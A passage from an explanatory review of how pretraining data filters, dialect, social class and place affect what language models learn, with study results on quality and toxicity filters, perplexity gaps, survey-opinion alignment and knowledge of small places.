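Topic may explain much of this. The copy of GPT-3's filter put 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages in the bottom tenth of all scores, and 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth. Home inspectors and realtors aren't usually poor, but their pages mostly advertise services. In the team's regressions, many topics had a larger effect on the quality scores than the site's continent or its type of owner (individual or organisation). Those regressions left out prestige, so it's unclear whether prestige would still be linked to scores among pages on the same topic. The sample also covers only people who have a website and describe themselves on it, which probably excludes most people in low-paid jobs.

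Lucy and colleagues found one result that goes against the second premise. They expected organisations' pages to do better than individuals', since organisations can pay for editing, but individuals' pages did better on almost every filter. If a developer used the copy of GPT-3's filter and kept only the top tenth of pages, 15% of individuals' pages would remain, compared with 8% of organisations', and individuals' share of the pages would rise from 25% to 37%. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter and more repetitive, and many are product listings. Even among pages on the same topic, individuals' pages usually did better, except on the filter based on Wikipedia's references.

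This result differs from the one for school opinion pieces, where the same kind of filter penalised "I" and "we", because the texts being compared are different. A personal blog looks quite literary next to a page of pump specifications, even though it looks informal next to an essay on the election.

School articles also look better when compared with the websites' pages, the top tenth of which scored 0.19 or higher. If the two copies of the filter score text alike, the averages of both hypothetical schools, 0.24 for the rural one and 0.36 for the urban one, would be in that top tenth. A developer who kept everything above 0.19 might therefore keep much of both schools' writing. The gap between the schools would matter more under a stricter cutoff, or under OpenAI's rule, which is more likely to keep text the higher it scores.

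### Countries and language identification

Filters that identify English had the clearest geographic effect. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic explains some of the difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were grouped under equipment and production, a topic that scored poorly everywhere. But Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language filters, even after adjustment for topic and length.

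Lucy and colleagues found two reasons. The filters sometimes misclassified English text that contained many names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. Other pages mixed languages, such as by giving the same notice in English and Chinese, and a filter that gives each document a single label may discard both versions. The true losses are probably larger, because the team had already dropped pages that another language filter rated as less than 50% likely to be English.

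The same thing could happen within the United States. A church bulletin in south Texas that switches between Spanish and English might fail both an English filter and a Spanish one. This is a guess based on how the filters work, since the study didn't compare American regions.

The team found no significant relationship between a country's gross domestic product (GDP) and its scores. Three filters showed a weak one at first, but it disappeared when the team removed China, which has a huge economy and very low scores. The team used total GDP, not GDP per person, so India ranks far above Norway. The result shows that filters don't systematically favour large economies, but they might still favour places where people have more money.

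### Filters that reward explanations

Most of the quality filters in that study reward likeness to Wikipedia, books or popular links. Two influential newer ones look for something else.

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of the FineWeb corpus. To make it, the developers used Llama 3, a Meta language model, to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a focus on what children learn in primary and middle school. They trained a small classifier to predict these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of FineWeb.

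*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifier used to filter DCLM, another English web corpus. The classifier learned from two kinds of good example. One is OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers generated mostly by language models. The other is high-scoring posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The Olmo team uses the same type of filter.

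No one appears to have published scores for rural newsletters or personal posts from either FineWeb-Edu's classifier or DCLM's, so how they would treat such text has to be inferred. A rural garden club's newsletter might announce Tuesday's meeting, thank a member for ploughing snow from the car park and list prices for the plant sale. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably give it a 0 or a 1, because it contains nothing a school would teach. DCLM's would probably reject it too, because an announcement doesn't resemble an answer to a question. A column in the same newsletter on why tomatoes split after heavy rain might pass both. The corpus would then include gardening advice that is available elsewhere but lose local names and events that may not be recorded anywhere else.

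The older filters might have been more likely to keep it. In Lucy and colleagues' data, pages from sites about clubs and their members ranked higher than average. The copy of GPT-3's filter put 17% of them in its top tenth, and the filter based on Wikipedia's references put 23% there. Many of these may be city sports clubs, so the figures are weak evidence about rural ones.

Suppose a woman posts about driving ninety minutes to give birth after her local hospital closed. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably score the post low unless she also explained something like how hospital funding works. DCLM's score is harder to predict. Popular Reddit explanations are chatty and full of "you", so her informal style might lower her score less than it would have with GPT-3's filter, but her post is still a story rather than an explanation. Swearing could also lower her score with some model-based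 raters. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), GPT-4o mini judged web text line by line and sometimes labelled phrases as mild as "shut up" as toxic, and the researchers had to adjust its labels by hand.

There is some direct evidence that a newer filter can unintentionally reduce the amount of one kind of text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared DCLM's classifier with a method that picks documents unlike those it has already picked. DCLM's classifier kept too little text about code, and models trained on its selection were worse at predicting code. The experiment didn't measure effects on text from different communities. Programmers notice when a model gets worse at code, but a similar loss of text from rural counties could easily go unnoticed.

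### African American Language

*Data Caricatures* covers more recent filters, including those of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and examines dialect instead of income or place. The dialect is African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. The researchers used a detector to find documents in this dialect in 12 corpora, then compared how 16 filters scored them with how the filters scored documents in mainstream white English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the documents in African American Language.

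The corpus counts allow two rough before-and-after comparisons. Google's C4 corpus left out any page that contained a word from a list of banned words. This filter removed 37% of the documents that the detector had labelled as African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents. The detector gave the same label to 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, or about a thirtieth of FineWeb's share.

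However, the detector is not very reliable on web pages, because it was trained on tweets. Three native speakers checked a sample of C4 documents and found features of African American Language in only 31% of those the detector rated 80% to 90% likely to be in that variety, and in 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The test of 16 filters drew on a different corpus but also used documents that the detector rated at least 80% likely, so a lot of what the filters rejected may have been junk. Those documents were also about a third shorter than the mainstream ones, and many filters give shorter texts lower scores.

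A second test used more dependable sources: tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics. This test had no mainstream English for comparison, so it can't confirm the tilt, but it suggests that filters aren't the main thing keeping natural speech in this variety out of training data. Transcripts of it are rare online, and the researchers conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

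None of this measures class or region directly, since African American Language has speakers of every income. The study comes closest with its finding that sentences that leave out "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common grammatical feature before filtering with C4's word list and much less prominent afterward. The researchers suggest that such shifts in grammar could affect Southern or working-class speakers differently from others.

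### Toxicity filters and text about groups

Developers also use *toxicity filters*, which are word lists and classifiers meant to remove abusive or sexual text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four of these filters on sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They also tested three *guardrails*, which are models that check prompts and answers while people use a chatbot and so don't affect the corpus.

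The filters differed greatly in how they treated sentences that mention Central Americans, a category that includes Mexicans in the United Nations scheme the team used.

| System | Sentences mentioning Central Americans that it flagged |
|---|---|
| List of sexual words, as used for C4 | 99.3% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 8.1% |
| HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language | 0.4% |
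| List of slurs | 0.2% |
| Guardrails: Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard, MD-Judge | 98.7%, 95.9%, 65.9% |

Among sentences about Central Americans that at least one of the four filters had flagged, 99% contained a word from the sexual list, compared with 46% for Western Europeans. These rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged, such as an unobjectionable one about a Honduran nurse, so they don't measure how much of all web text about Central Americans the list removes. One possible cause of the difference is that pornographic sites often label people by nationality, in which case the pattern would come from the web and not from a bias in the list.

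The sample sizes are also hard to check. The regional data had 9,975 sentences across 17 regions, and the team analysed the ten regions with at least 50, but the paper gives no count for Central America. A rate of 0.2% requires at least about 400 sentences, though these could still come from a few similar websites. The paper's totals don't match either. It reports 72,659 flagged and 257,210 unflagged sentences, which add up to 329,869, but gives the combined set as 308,308.

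Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This suggests the filters remove a lot of text needlessly. However, the team oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the rate for ordinary flagged text could be quite different.

The audit is about subjects, not authors, so it bears only indirectly on the second premise. The team leaves socioeconomic status to future work.

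Toxicity lists also seem to remove much less than quality filters do. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), an earlier study by Stranisci and Christian Hardmeier, the same list of sexual words removed 1% to 4.2% of the mentions of people, places and other named things in a sample. Quality filters based on similarity to good documents removed 11.2% to 44.6%, but left most of the toxic text in place. The choice of quality filter is therefore likely to affect a community's overall share of a corpus more than the choice of toxicity list.

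### Rewriting pages instead of removing them

Some developers now have a language model rewrite low-scoring pages instead of discarding them. This could preserve information that a filter would remove, but probably not the way people wrote it. Suppose a farmer posts, "We might could get the hay in Thursday if the creek road ain't under water." A model asked for clear, encyclopedic prose might produce, "Farmers may be able to harvest hay on Thursday, depending on flooding." This version removes the dialect and the farmer's voice, and it no longer mentions the creek road.

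Rewriting could raise a rural community's representation ratio as a subject while lowering its ratio as an author. The new tokens shouldn't be counted as rural writing just because the original page was rural. The text would also become more uniform, since one model would supply the wording for millions of pages by different people. These predictions would be easy to test by counting dialect features and local place names in the same pages before and after rewriting.

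### The case from benchmarks

Developers defend filtering by arguing that quality is whatever makes a model better, and their evidence now comes largely from *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions with known answers. The gains from filtering can be large. In a test with small models trained on equal amounts of text, using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

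A common objection is that the benchmarks favor the same kind of text as the filter. FineWeb-Edu's classifier selects text that would help a schoolchild, and the dataset's biggest gain was on questions written for schoolchildren. Ben Allal and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM by training the same small model on each.

| Benchmark | What it tests | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 37.5% | 35.5% |
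| ARC | School science | 57.5% | 53.5% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday description continues | 60.1% | 62.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 36.2% | 40.1% |

Models trained on each corpus did better on the tests that resemble it. Ben Allal and colleagues make the same connection, noting that FineWeb-Edu favours educational material and DCLM has more conversational text. *Data Caricatures* points out that common benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so developers have little reason to notice if a filter removes it.

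Part of the gain may also come from leaked test questions. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) found that quality filters tend to give very high scores to web pages that reproduce benchmark questions. This is unsurprising, since exam questions with worked answers are very educational. The paper reports exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, compared with 1% in the data of its predecessor. Some matches don't indicate a leak, because a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" appears in many places.

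The same team also had a language model rate pages for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, rather than educational value, and trained French-English models on the pages that rated highly. Another language model tended to judge the new models' passages better than those of comparable models, but their benchmark scores were mediocre. Benchmarks can evidently fail to measure some improvements in writing, although Godey and colleagues acknowledge that technical choices in training may have lowered the scores. Their filter might not help people who write in dialect either, because it gives lower ratings to pages with incorrect grammar.

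The benchmark gains still benefit the communities that lose text. A student in a remote county who asks a chatbot why the moon has phases needs a model that knows school science, whoever wrote the pages it learned from. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better than models trained on FineWeb at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting general web pages, Reddit posts and a collection of tweets in African American English. They were also worse at predicting 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, so the educational filter removed at least some text that a developer could reasonably want less of.

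## How models handle the language and views of lower-income and regional groups

The third premise is that models handle the language and places of underrepresented communities worse because text is missing. For language, there is much less evidence on class than on dialect or nationality. In *Impoverished Language Technology*, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy surveyed research on language technology and found only 20 papers that mention socioeconomic status. Several of the best experiments therefore compare groups that include both rich and poor people, such as speakers of African American Language or people who use British spelling.

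### Perplexity

Many of these experiments measure perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly. The model reads the text one token at a time and, before each one, gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came, then:

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)**

Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives each word in "you might go" a probability of 1 in 10. The three probabilities multiply to 1 in 1,000, and the perplexity is the cube root of 1,000, or 10. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If the phrase is instead the Southern "you might could", and the model gives "could" a probability of 1 in 10,000, the product is 1 in a million. That one word raises the perplexity tenfold, to 100.

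Papers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. It is 2.3 for the first phrase and 4.6 for the second. An increase of 0.69 in the loss means that perplexity has doubled.

High perplexity means that a text was hard for the model to predict, which doesn't show that the model misinterpreted it. Someone from Boston may not expect to hear "might could" but still know what it means. Names, typing errors and originality can also make a text hard to predict, so a fair comparison between groups needs texts that are alike in almost everything except who wrote them.

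### English from different places

In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) collected English tweets posted within 25 kilometres of 927 airports and sorted them into 86,186 samples. Each sample had 250 tweets from one place, one for each of 250 common words such as "money", "school" and "family", so that samples from different places would cover roughly similar topics. They then measured the perplexity of every sample with six small models from 2022, three from the OPT family and three from BLOOM.

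The table gives average scores for the largest model the team tested from each family, in standard deviations from the worldwide average. A negative score means the model predicted the tweets better than average.

| Country | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Kenya | 0.21 | 0.56 |
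| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

The models did well for North America and Britain but badly for South and Southeast Asia. The pattern was much the same in larger and smaller models. The two model families also largely agreed, although they were trained on different corpora.

National wealth doesn't explain the pattern. Malaysia is much richer than Kenya or Pakistan, yet both models predicted its tweets worse. Dunn and colleagues found no clear relationship between perplexity and a country's income per person, its population, or the amount of international air travel through the local airport. BLOOM even predicted tweets from Mongolia better than tweets from Australia. This may be because many accounts that tweet in English from Mongolia belong to visitors or organisations, whose English may be closer to the American or British standard than a typical Australian's.

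Place names could account for some of the gaps. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity can't separate unfamiliar language from unfamiliar facts. A tweet about a traffic jam in Petaling Jaya, a city near Kuala Lumpur, might have a higher perplexity than the same tweet about Phoenix only because of the name.

These results also provide little evidence about class or urban-rural differences within a country. Every sample came from near an airport, so places two hours' drive from one aren't covered, and people who tweet are better off than average. The models showed no sign of favouring big coastal cities in the United States. Some of the best-predicted places in the world were in the middle and southwest of the country.

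Comparing American and British English can avoid the problem with names, because researchers can change one word and leave the rest of a sentence alone. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, including spellings such as -ize and -ise. They tested five pretrained models and their post-trained versions. All ten had a higher loss on the British version of a sentence, even when both versions had the same number of tokens.

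American English also predominates in the training text. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the matched spellings in six pretraining corpora, and American forms 76% of the matches in 21 post-training datasets. Whether American English is overrepresented depends on the comparison population. The United States has about 83% of the combined population of the US and Britain, and American spelling has a 75% share in C4, so the ratio of text share to population share is about 0.9. If the comparison population also included the many people in India, Nigeria and elsewhere who learned British conventions at school, the ratio would be well above 1.

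Models also tend to write in American English. Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models to answer questions in English, and a classifier labeled 66% to 79% of each model's answers as American. The classifier mislabels about one in ten passages of British news, so the true figures may be somewhat lower. When the researchers asked for British English, the figures fell to between 30% and 70%. The figure for StableLM 2, a small model from a British developer, barely changed. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into smaller units, divides the test words exactly as GPT-4's does, so a developer's location is a poor guide to the variety of English its model favors.

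### African American Language and Appalachian English

British spelling is prestigious, so a gap there may be a poor guide to how models treat dialects that schools and employers look down on. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for gaps at several stages between raw text and a model's answer. Most of the tests compare pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in standard American English and the other in African American Language.

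| Stage | What was compared | Result for African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Tokens per word in tweets | 0.07 more |
| Prediction after pretraining | Loss on reasoning problems | 0.56 higher |
| Learning | Similarity of the changes that each version would make to a model | 0.35, against 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English |
| Post-training | Scores that ten reward models gave the same answer | Eight differed by dialect, with no consistent direction |
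| Use | Accuracy on reasoning problems | 3.09 percentage points lower |

An increase of 0.56 in loss means that perplexity is about 75% higher, and the increase in perplexity ranged from 60% to 93% across the nine models. These models had not been through post-training, so the gap can arise without it.

Tokenization might explain the accuracy gap between the dialects. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and break up unusual ones, so "building" might be one token and "buildin'" three. Yang tested this by making nine post-trained models read text one character at a time. The gap widened in five of them and narrowed in four, so the way a tokenizer splits a question doesn't seem to be the main cause. But the models had learned from normally tokenized text, so the experiment can't rule out an effect during training.

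The "learning" row compares *gradients*. When a model trains on a document, the training program calculates a gradient, which specifies how to adjust each parameter to make that document more probable. The standard and dialect versions of the same problem had less similar gradients than two different problems in standard English. Randomly deleting 15% of the letters in a problem changed the gradient about as much as switching dialect did.

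A gradient depends on spelling and grammar as well as meaning, and the unrelated problems came from the same benchmark, so they had a similar style, which helps explain the result. But the result still suggests that more text in standard English would be a poor substitute for text in the dialect, since a model learns partly different things from each.

Developers train a *reward model* on people's ratings, then use it to score answers during post-training. Yang found that reward models did not consistently score dialect lower than standard English. On average, they scored standard English slightly higher in algorithm problems and African American Language slightly higher in logic and planning problems. A consistent penalty for dialect would steer other models away from it during post-training.

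Accuracy is the measure closest to what users would notice. Ordinary noise, such as swapped or missing letters, lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point or less, while the change of dialect lowered it by three points. The noise and the dialect had similar effects on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so perplexity is an unreliable guide to how much worse a model's answers will be. The accuracy gap persists in larger and newer models, including GPT-5.5.

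Appalachian English is the dialect in the paper most relevant to poor rural areas, but the evidence on it is slight. Yang found that Appalachian text needed more tokens than standard English, but the tests of loss and accuracy covered only African American Language. A program produced the Appalachian text by applying grammatical rules to standard English, so people from Appalachia may not have written any of it.

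Yang also notes that the ranking of dialects by token count loosely parallels the incomes of minority groups in the United States. The ranking includes only five dialects, so this could easily be a coincidence. Indian English needed fewer tokens than standard American English, even though OPT and BLOOM predicted Indian tweets badly. A program that imitates dialects by dropping words will shorten the text regardless of their speakers' incomes.

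### Social class

Film dialogue is useful for studying social class because viewers can usually tell which class a character belongs to. *Classist Tools* (2024), by Cercas Curry and colleagues, used it to study language technology and found that performance correlated with social class.

Fictional speech can show whether a tool performs worse on the words and grammar that audiences associate with working-class characters, but it is much weaker evidence about real speakers. A screenwriter with a degree may have written a docker's lines, exaggerating a few well-known features and missing others that real dockers use all the time. The lines also have to make sense to a national audience. A gap measured on film dialogue could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap for real speakers. Another drawback of popular films is that their scripts may be in a model's training data.

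In *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony*, Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared more than 150,000 college admissions essays by human applicants, about whom they had information, with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in response to the same questions. Most of the human essays came from Latino applicants to the University of California in 2016–17, and the rest from applicants to an engineering school at a selective private university. All the human essays predate ChatGPT.

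The team described each essay with 76 measures of style, such as how often it used verbs or long words. On most of the measures that differed by applicants' background, the models' essays were closer to those of applicants with a college-educated parent. They were also closer to those of applicants from ZIP codes with high *economic connectedness*, a measure of how common friendships are between poorer and richer people. A ZIP code can score highly only if its poorer residents know richer people, so scores tend to be higher in better-off areas.

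To consider all the measures together, the team matched each AI essay with the most similar human essay. The table compares the applicants who wrote those human essays with all the applicants.

| | All applicants | Closest to GPT-3.5's essays | Closest to GPT-4's essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public university: economic connectedness | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Public university: no parent with a degree | 56% | 54% | 56% |
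| Private university: economic connectedness | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Private university: no parent with a degree | 20% | 4% | 7% |

The tilt towards advantage is clear among the private university's applicants but slight among the public university's. Alvero and colleagues found a much stronger tilt with a second method. They fitted a regression to predict the connectedness of a public applicant's ZIP code from the style of the essay, then applied it to the AI essays. The average prediction for GPT-3.5 was 1.33, higher than the connectedness of 90% of the applicants' ZIP codes.

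That figure probably exaggerates the resemblance. The models used long words much more consistently than the applicants did, and on many other measures their essays were further from every group of applicants than the groups were from one another. The regression was fitted only to human essays, so it has to extrapolate when given a style that few humans have. The essays that most resembled GPT-3.5's came from places with an average score of 0.87, not 1.33. Alvero and colleagues stress that the models don't write like any particular group.

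ZIP code scores describe an area and may not fit every applicant who lives there, but applicants reported their own parents' education, so that part of the result doesn't have this problem. The task may also have affected the results, because a college essay calls for a fairly formal style and the researchers didn't tell the models anything about the applicant. The results show what the models wrote by default, and the models might reply differently to someone who writes informally.

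Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, tested whether models adjust to the person writing. They collected about 3,700 Reddit posts and 1,100 YouTube captions, searching for material on poverty, benefits and frugality to find people of lower status, and for hobbies such as golf and sailing to find people of higher status. They gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each text and asked for the rest, then compared the models' versions with the originals on 94 measures of style.

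The models adapted only a little. Telling them to copy the style of the opening made hardly any difference. When the prompt also included the writer's status, lower or upper, the models changed more, but often by exaggerating. For example, all four used shorter words than the real lower-status writers and longer words than the upper-status ones. Two wrote longer posts for upper-status writers, whose real posts tended to be shorter.

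The result is less informative than it seems, because the two groups wrote very similarly. The lower-status Reddit posts scored at a US school grade of 7.04 on one readability formula, and the upper-status posts at 7.18. A model that wrote the same way for both groups would therefore come close to matching both.

The groups are also defined by topic, not income. A well-paid engineer can enjoy reading about frugality, and a caddie can post about golf. Bassignana and colleagues focus on grammar and style to keep topic from affecting the comparison, but some of their measures still depend on it. Someone asking for help with an overdue bill will write "I" more often than someone comparing golf clubs, whatever either earns.

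The paper also reports that models imitate upper-status style more effectively. The evidence comes from a smaller experiment that used one model, Gemma, and only Reddit posts. The difference appeared when the researchers gave Gemma 80 words of each post instead of 20. With evidence this limited, the result is more a reason to run a larger test than a finding about models in general.

### Whose survey answers models match

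A model could handle a group's grammar perfectly and still give answers that reflect other people's views. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. They compared the probabilities each model gave the options with the answers of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

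Their score depends on how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other:

**score = 1 − (average distance moved ÷ largest possible distance)**

Suppose everyone in a group chooses the first of four options, which run from "a great deal" to "not at all". If the model puts all its probability on the second option, the answers have to move one step out of a possible three, so the score is 0.67. If the model puts all its probability on the last option, the score is 0.

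The study included models with and without training on human feedback, so it offers some evidence on where the models' views came from. The table compares two OpenAI models.

| Political views of the group | davinci (pretrained only) | text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
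| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The pretrained model matched conservatives and liberals about equally well. The later model matched every group less well, with the largest drop for conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues report a similar shift towards educated and wealthy people in models trained on feedback.

The later model scored lower partly because its answers were so certain. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, and no large group of people is that unanimous. A pretrained model that spreads its probability over all the options will resemble most groups moderately well without reflecting the views of any of them. So the even scores in the first column may show only that the model didn't strongly favor any answer.

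*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports a similar test of ten more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. It compares their answers with those of 50,116 people who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. The models' answers were closer to those of people with more education and higher incomes. Education, income, occupation and religion stand out in the results. The paper also tests for differences between urban and rural respondents but doesn't single them out, so any gap was probably less marked.

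The country someone lived in explained about as much of the variation in how well models matched people as all 15 personal characteristics in the study combined. Together, the two explained considerably more than either alone. Models matched people in western European countries better, and differences in education, income and the other characteristics couldn't fully account for this. The researchers questioned the models only in English, which might have improved the match for some countries more than others.

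*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found the opposite pattern for education. It used the World Values Survey to score five models out of 100 on how well they matched different groups. The average score was 78.2 for people with only early childhood education, 73.9 for those with bachelor's degrees and 73.1 for those with doctorates. All five models matched the least educated group better than the most educated one.

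The studies used different models and surveys, but how they measured a match could also affect their results. Wightman and colleagues took each model's most common answer to a question and measured its distance from each person's answer. If a model's most common answer is 3 on a five-point scale, a group whose members all choose 3 gets a perfect score of 1. If half of another group chooses 1 and the other half chooses 5, its average answer is also 3, but its score is only 0.6. A group whose members disagree strongly, or tend to choose the ends of a scale, will score poorly even if the model isn't biased towards either side. Comparing a model's whole spread of answers with each group's could reverse the ranking of the two groups.

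The claim that models share the views of richer and better educated people has good support in Europe and some in the United States, but it may not hold worldwide or on every measure. A poor match with a group's views isn't always a fault. Santurkar and colleagues point out that developers wouldn't want a model to match a group's racist views.

### Pretraining text or post-training

Gaps in how well models predict different groups' language exist before post-training. OPT and BLOOM were pretrained models, as were the nine that predicted African American Language less well. The gap between British and American English was larger after post-training in all five model pairs that Nayeem and Rafiei tested, but this doesn't show that post-training taught the models to prefer American English. Post-training often makes a model more certain of its predictions, which could widen many existing gaps.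 The researchers say that isolating the cause would take a controlled experiment.

It is harder to show that a shortage of text causes the gaps in pretrained models, because some writing may be hard to predict however much of it a model has seen. In a dialect without a standard spelling, for example, some writers may write "going to", others "gonna" and others "gon". A model has to divide its probability among the three, so its perplexity will be higher even after training on billions of examples. Yang trained no models, so that study can't distinguish this explanation from a lack of text.

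The British results are better evidence that the quantity of training text matters. British spelling is as standardised as American spelling, the sentences differed in only one form, and the models preferred the form that is more common in the training corpora. The case would be stronger if the British forms that are rarest in the corpora also had the largest penalties.

The comparison of models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu comes closer to a proper experiment. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the filtered corpus, were worse at predicting tweets in African American English. But the filter also removed many other kinds of text, including informal writing in general, so the result shows that changing the corpus can widen a gap, but not how much of the change came from losing text in the dialect.

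For survey answers, post-training looks more important. Santurkar and colleagues found the shift in models trained on human feedback, although a developer may have changed other things between two models. The essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't help settle the question, because both models had been post-trained and the study included no versions without post-training. If post-training is what moves models' answers towards those of educated and wealthy people, adding more text by poorer people to the pretraining corpus might make models better at predicting how poorer people write without doing much to change whose views the models express.

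## What models know about smaller and poorer places

The third premise implies that models will know less about a community's places if the corpus has less text about them. The evidence linking text to performance is stronger here than for dialect, because researchers have counted the documents that contain a fact, deleted them and retrained a model. It is less clear which places are affected, because most studies compare big cities with smaller ones, or rich countries with poor ones, and few cover the countryside.

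### Why models learn rare facts poorly

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rare facts, explains that a fact seen only once or twice in training has little lasting effect on a model, because later training on more common material can overwrite it. The model may also fail to learn a rare fact because a generic guess already predicts the text fairly well. Suppose a corpus mentions a remote county's clinic twice, and most rural clinics in the corpus have names like "Pine County Family Health Center". A model that has learned this pattern will predict much of any such name correctly, so training does little to make it store this particular one. When someone asks for the clinic's name, the model may produce a convincing name that belongs to no clinic. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models are more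 likely to invent information about concepts that are rare in their training text.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a trivia question changes with the number of relevant training documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten such documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. Accuracy rose roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase, so doubling the text would add only about 3 points. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

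To test for causation, the team trained a model on C4, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had only a few, since the first model had rarely answered them correctly. This is close to the experiment needed for the third premise, although it tested general trivia rather than knowledge of places.

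Larger models need less text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. They fitted this formula to the 16 models best suited to the comparison:

**quality = σ(α × log₁₀P + β × log₁₀S + γ)**

P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic size together explained 60% of the variation in quality. On average, quality rose by about 0.08 with ten times as many works on a topic and, among the Llama models, by about 0.22 with ten times as many parameters. A big enough model can therefore partly make up for scarce text.

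A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without first writing out their reasoning. Obscure facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones, but the models were much worse at recalling them. When models could reason first, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly.

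For facts like these, better post-training might help more than extra text. But Wikipedia is unusually well represented in training text. A clinic's opening hours may appear only on one county web page that no crawler saved, and then a model can't recover them by reasoning.

### Text about a place and text from it

Kandpal and colleagues counted documents regardless of who wrote them. A model can therefore learn a lot about a place with hardly any writers if outsiders describe it often enough, as they do in Wikipedia's articles on rural America. But outsiders are less likely to record local details such as which road floods in March or which dentist accepts new patients, so models should be less accurate about these.

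How much a model learns also depends on the total amount of text, not the amount per resident. Campanella and van der Goot (2024), in *Big City Bias*, searched Wikipedia for the largest and smallest metropolitan areas in the United States. "New York, NY" had 114,067 results and "Eagle Pass, TX" had 1,516. New York's area has over 300 times as many people but only 75 times as many results, so Eagle Pass has about four times as many results per resident. (The comparison is rough, since many pages mention New York without adding "NY".)

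Eagle Pass would therefore be better represented as a subject than New York, as measured by the representation ratio, but a model would still have far less text about Eagle Pass to learn from. Small places can be at a disadvantage without being underrepresented. Bringing every place's ratio to 1 would not remove that disadvantage and could make it worse.

### Jobs and commutes in 384 metropolitan areas

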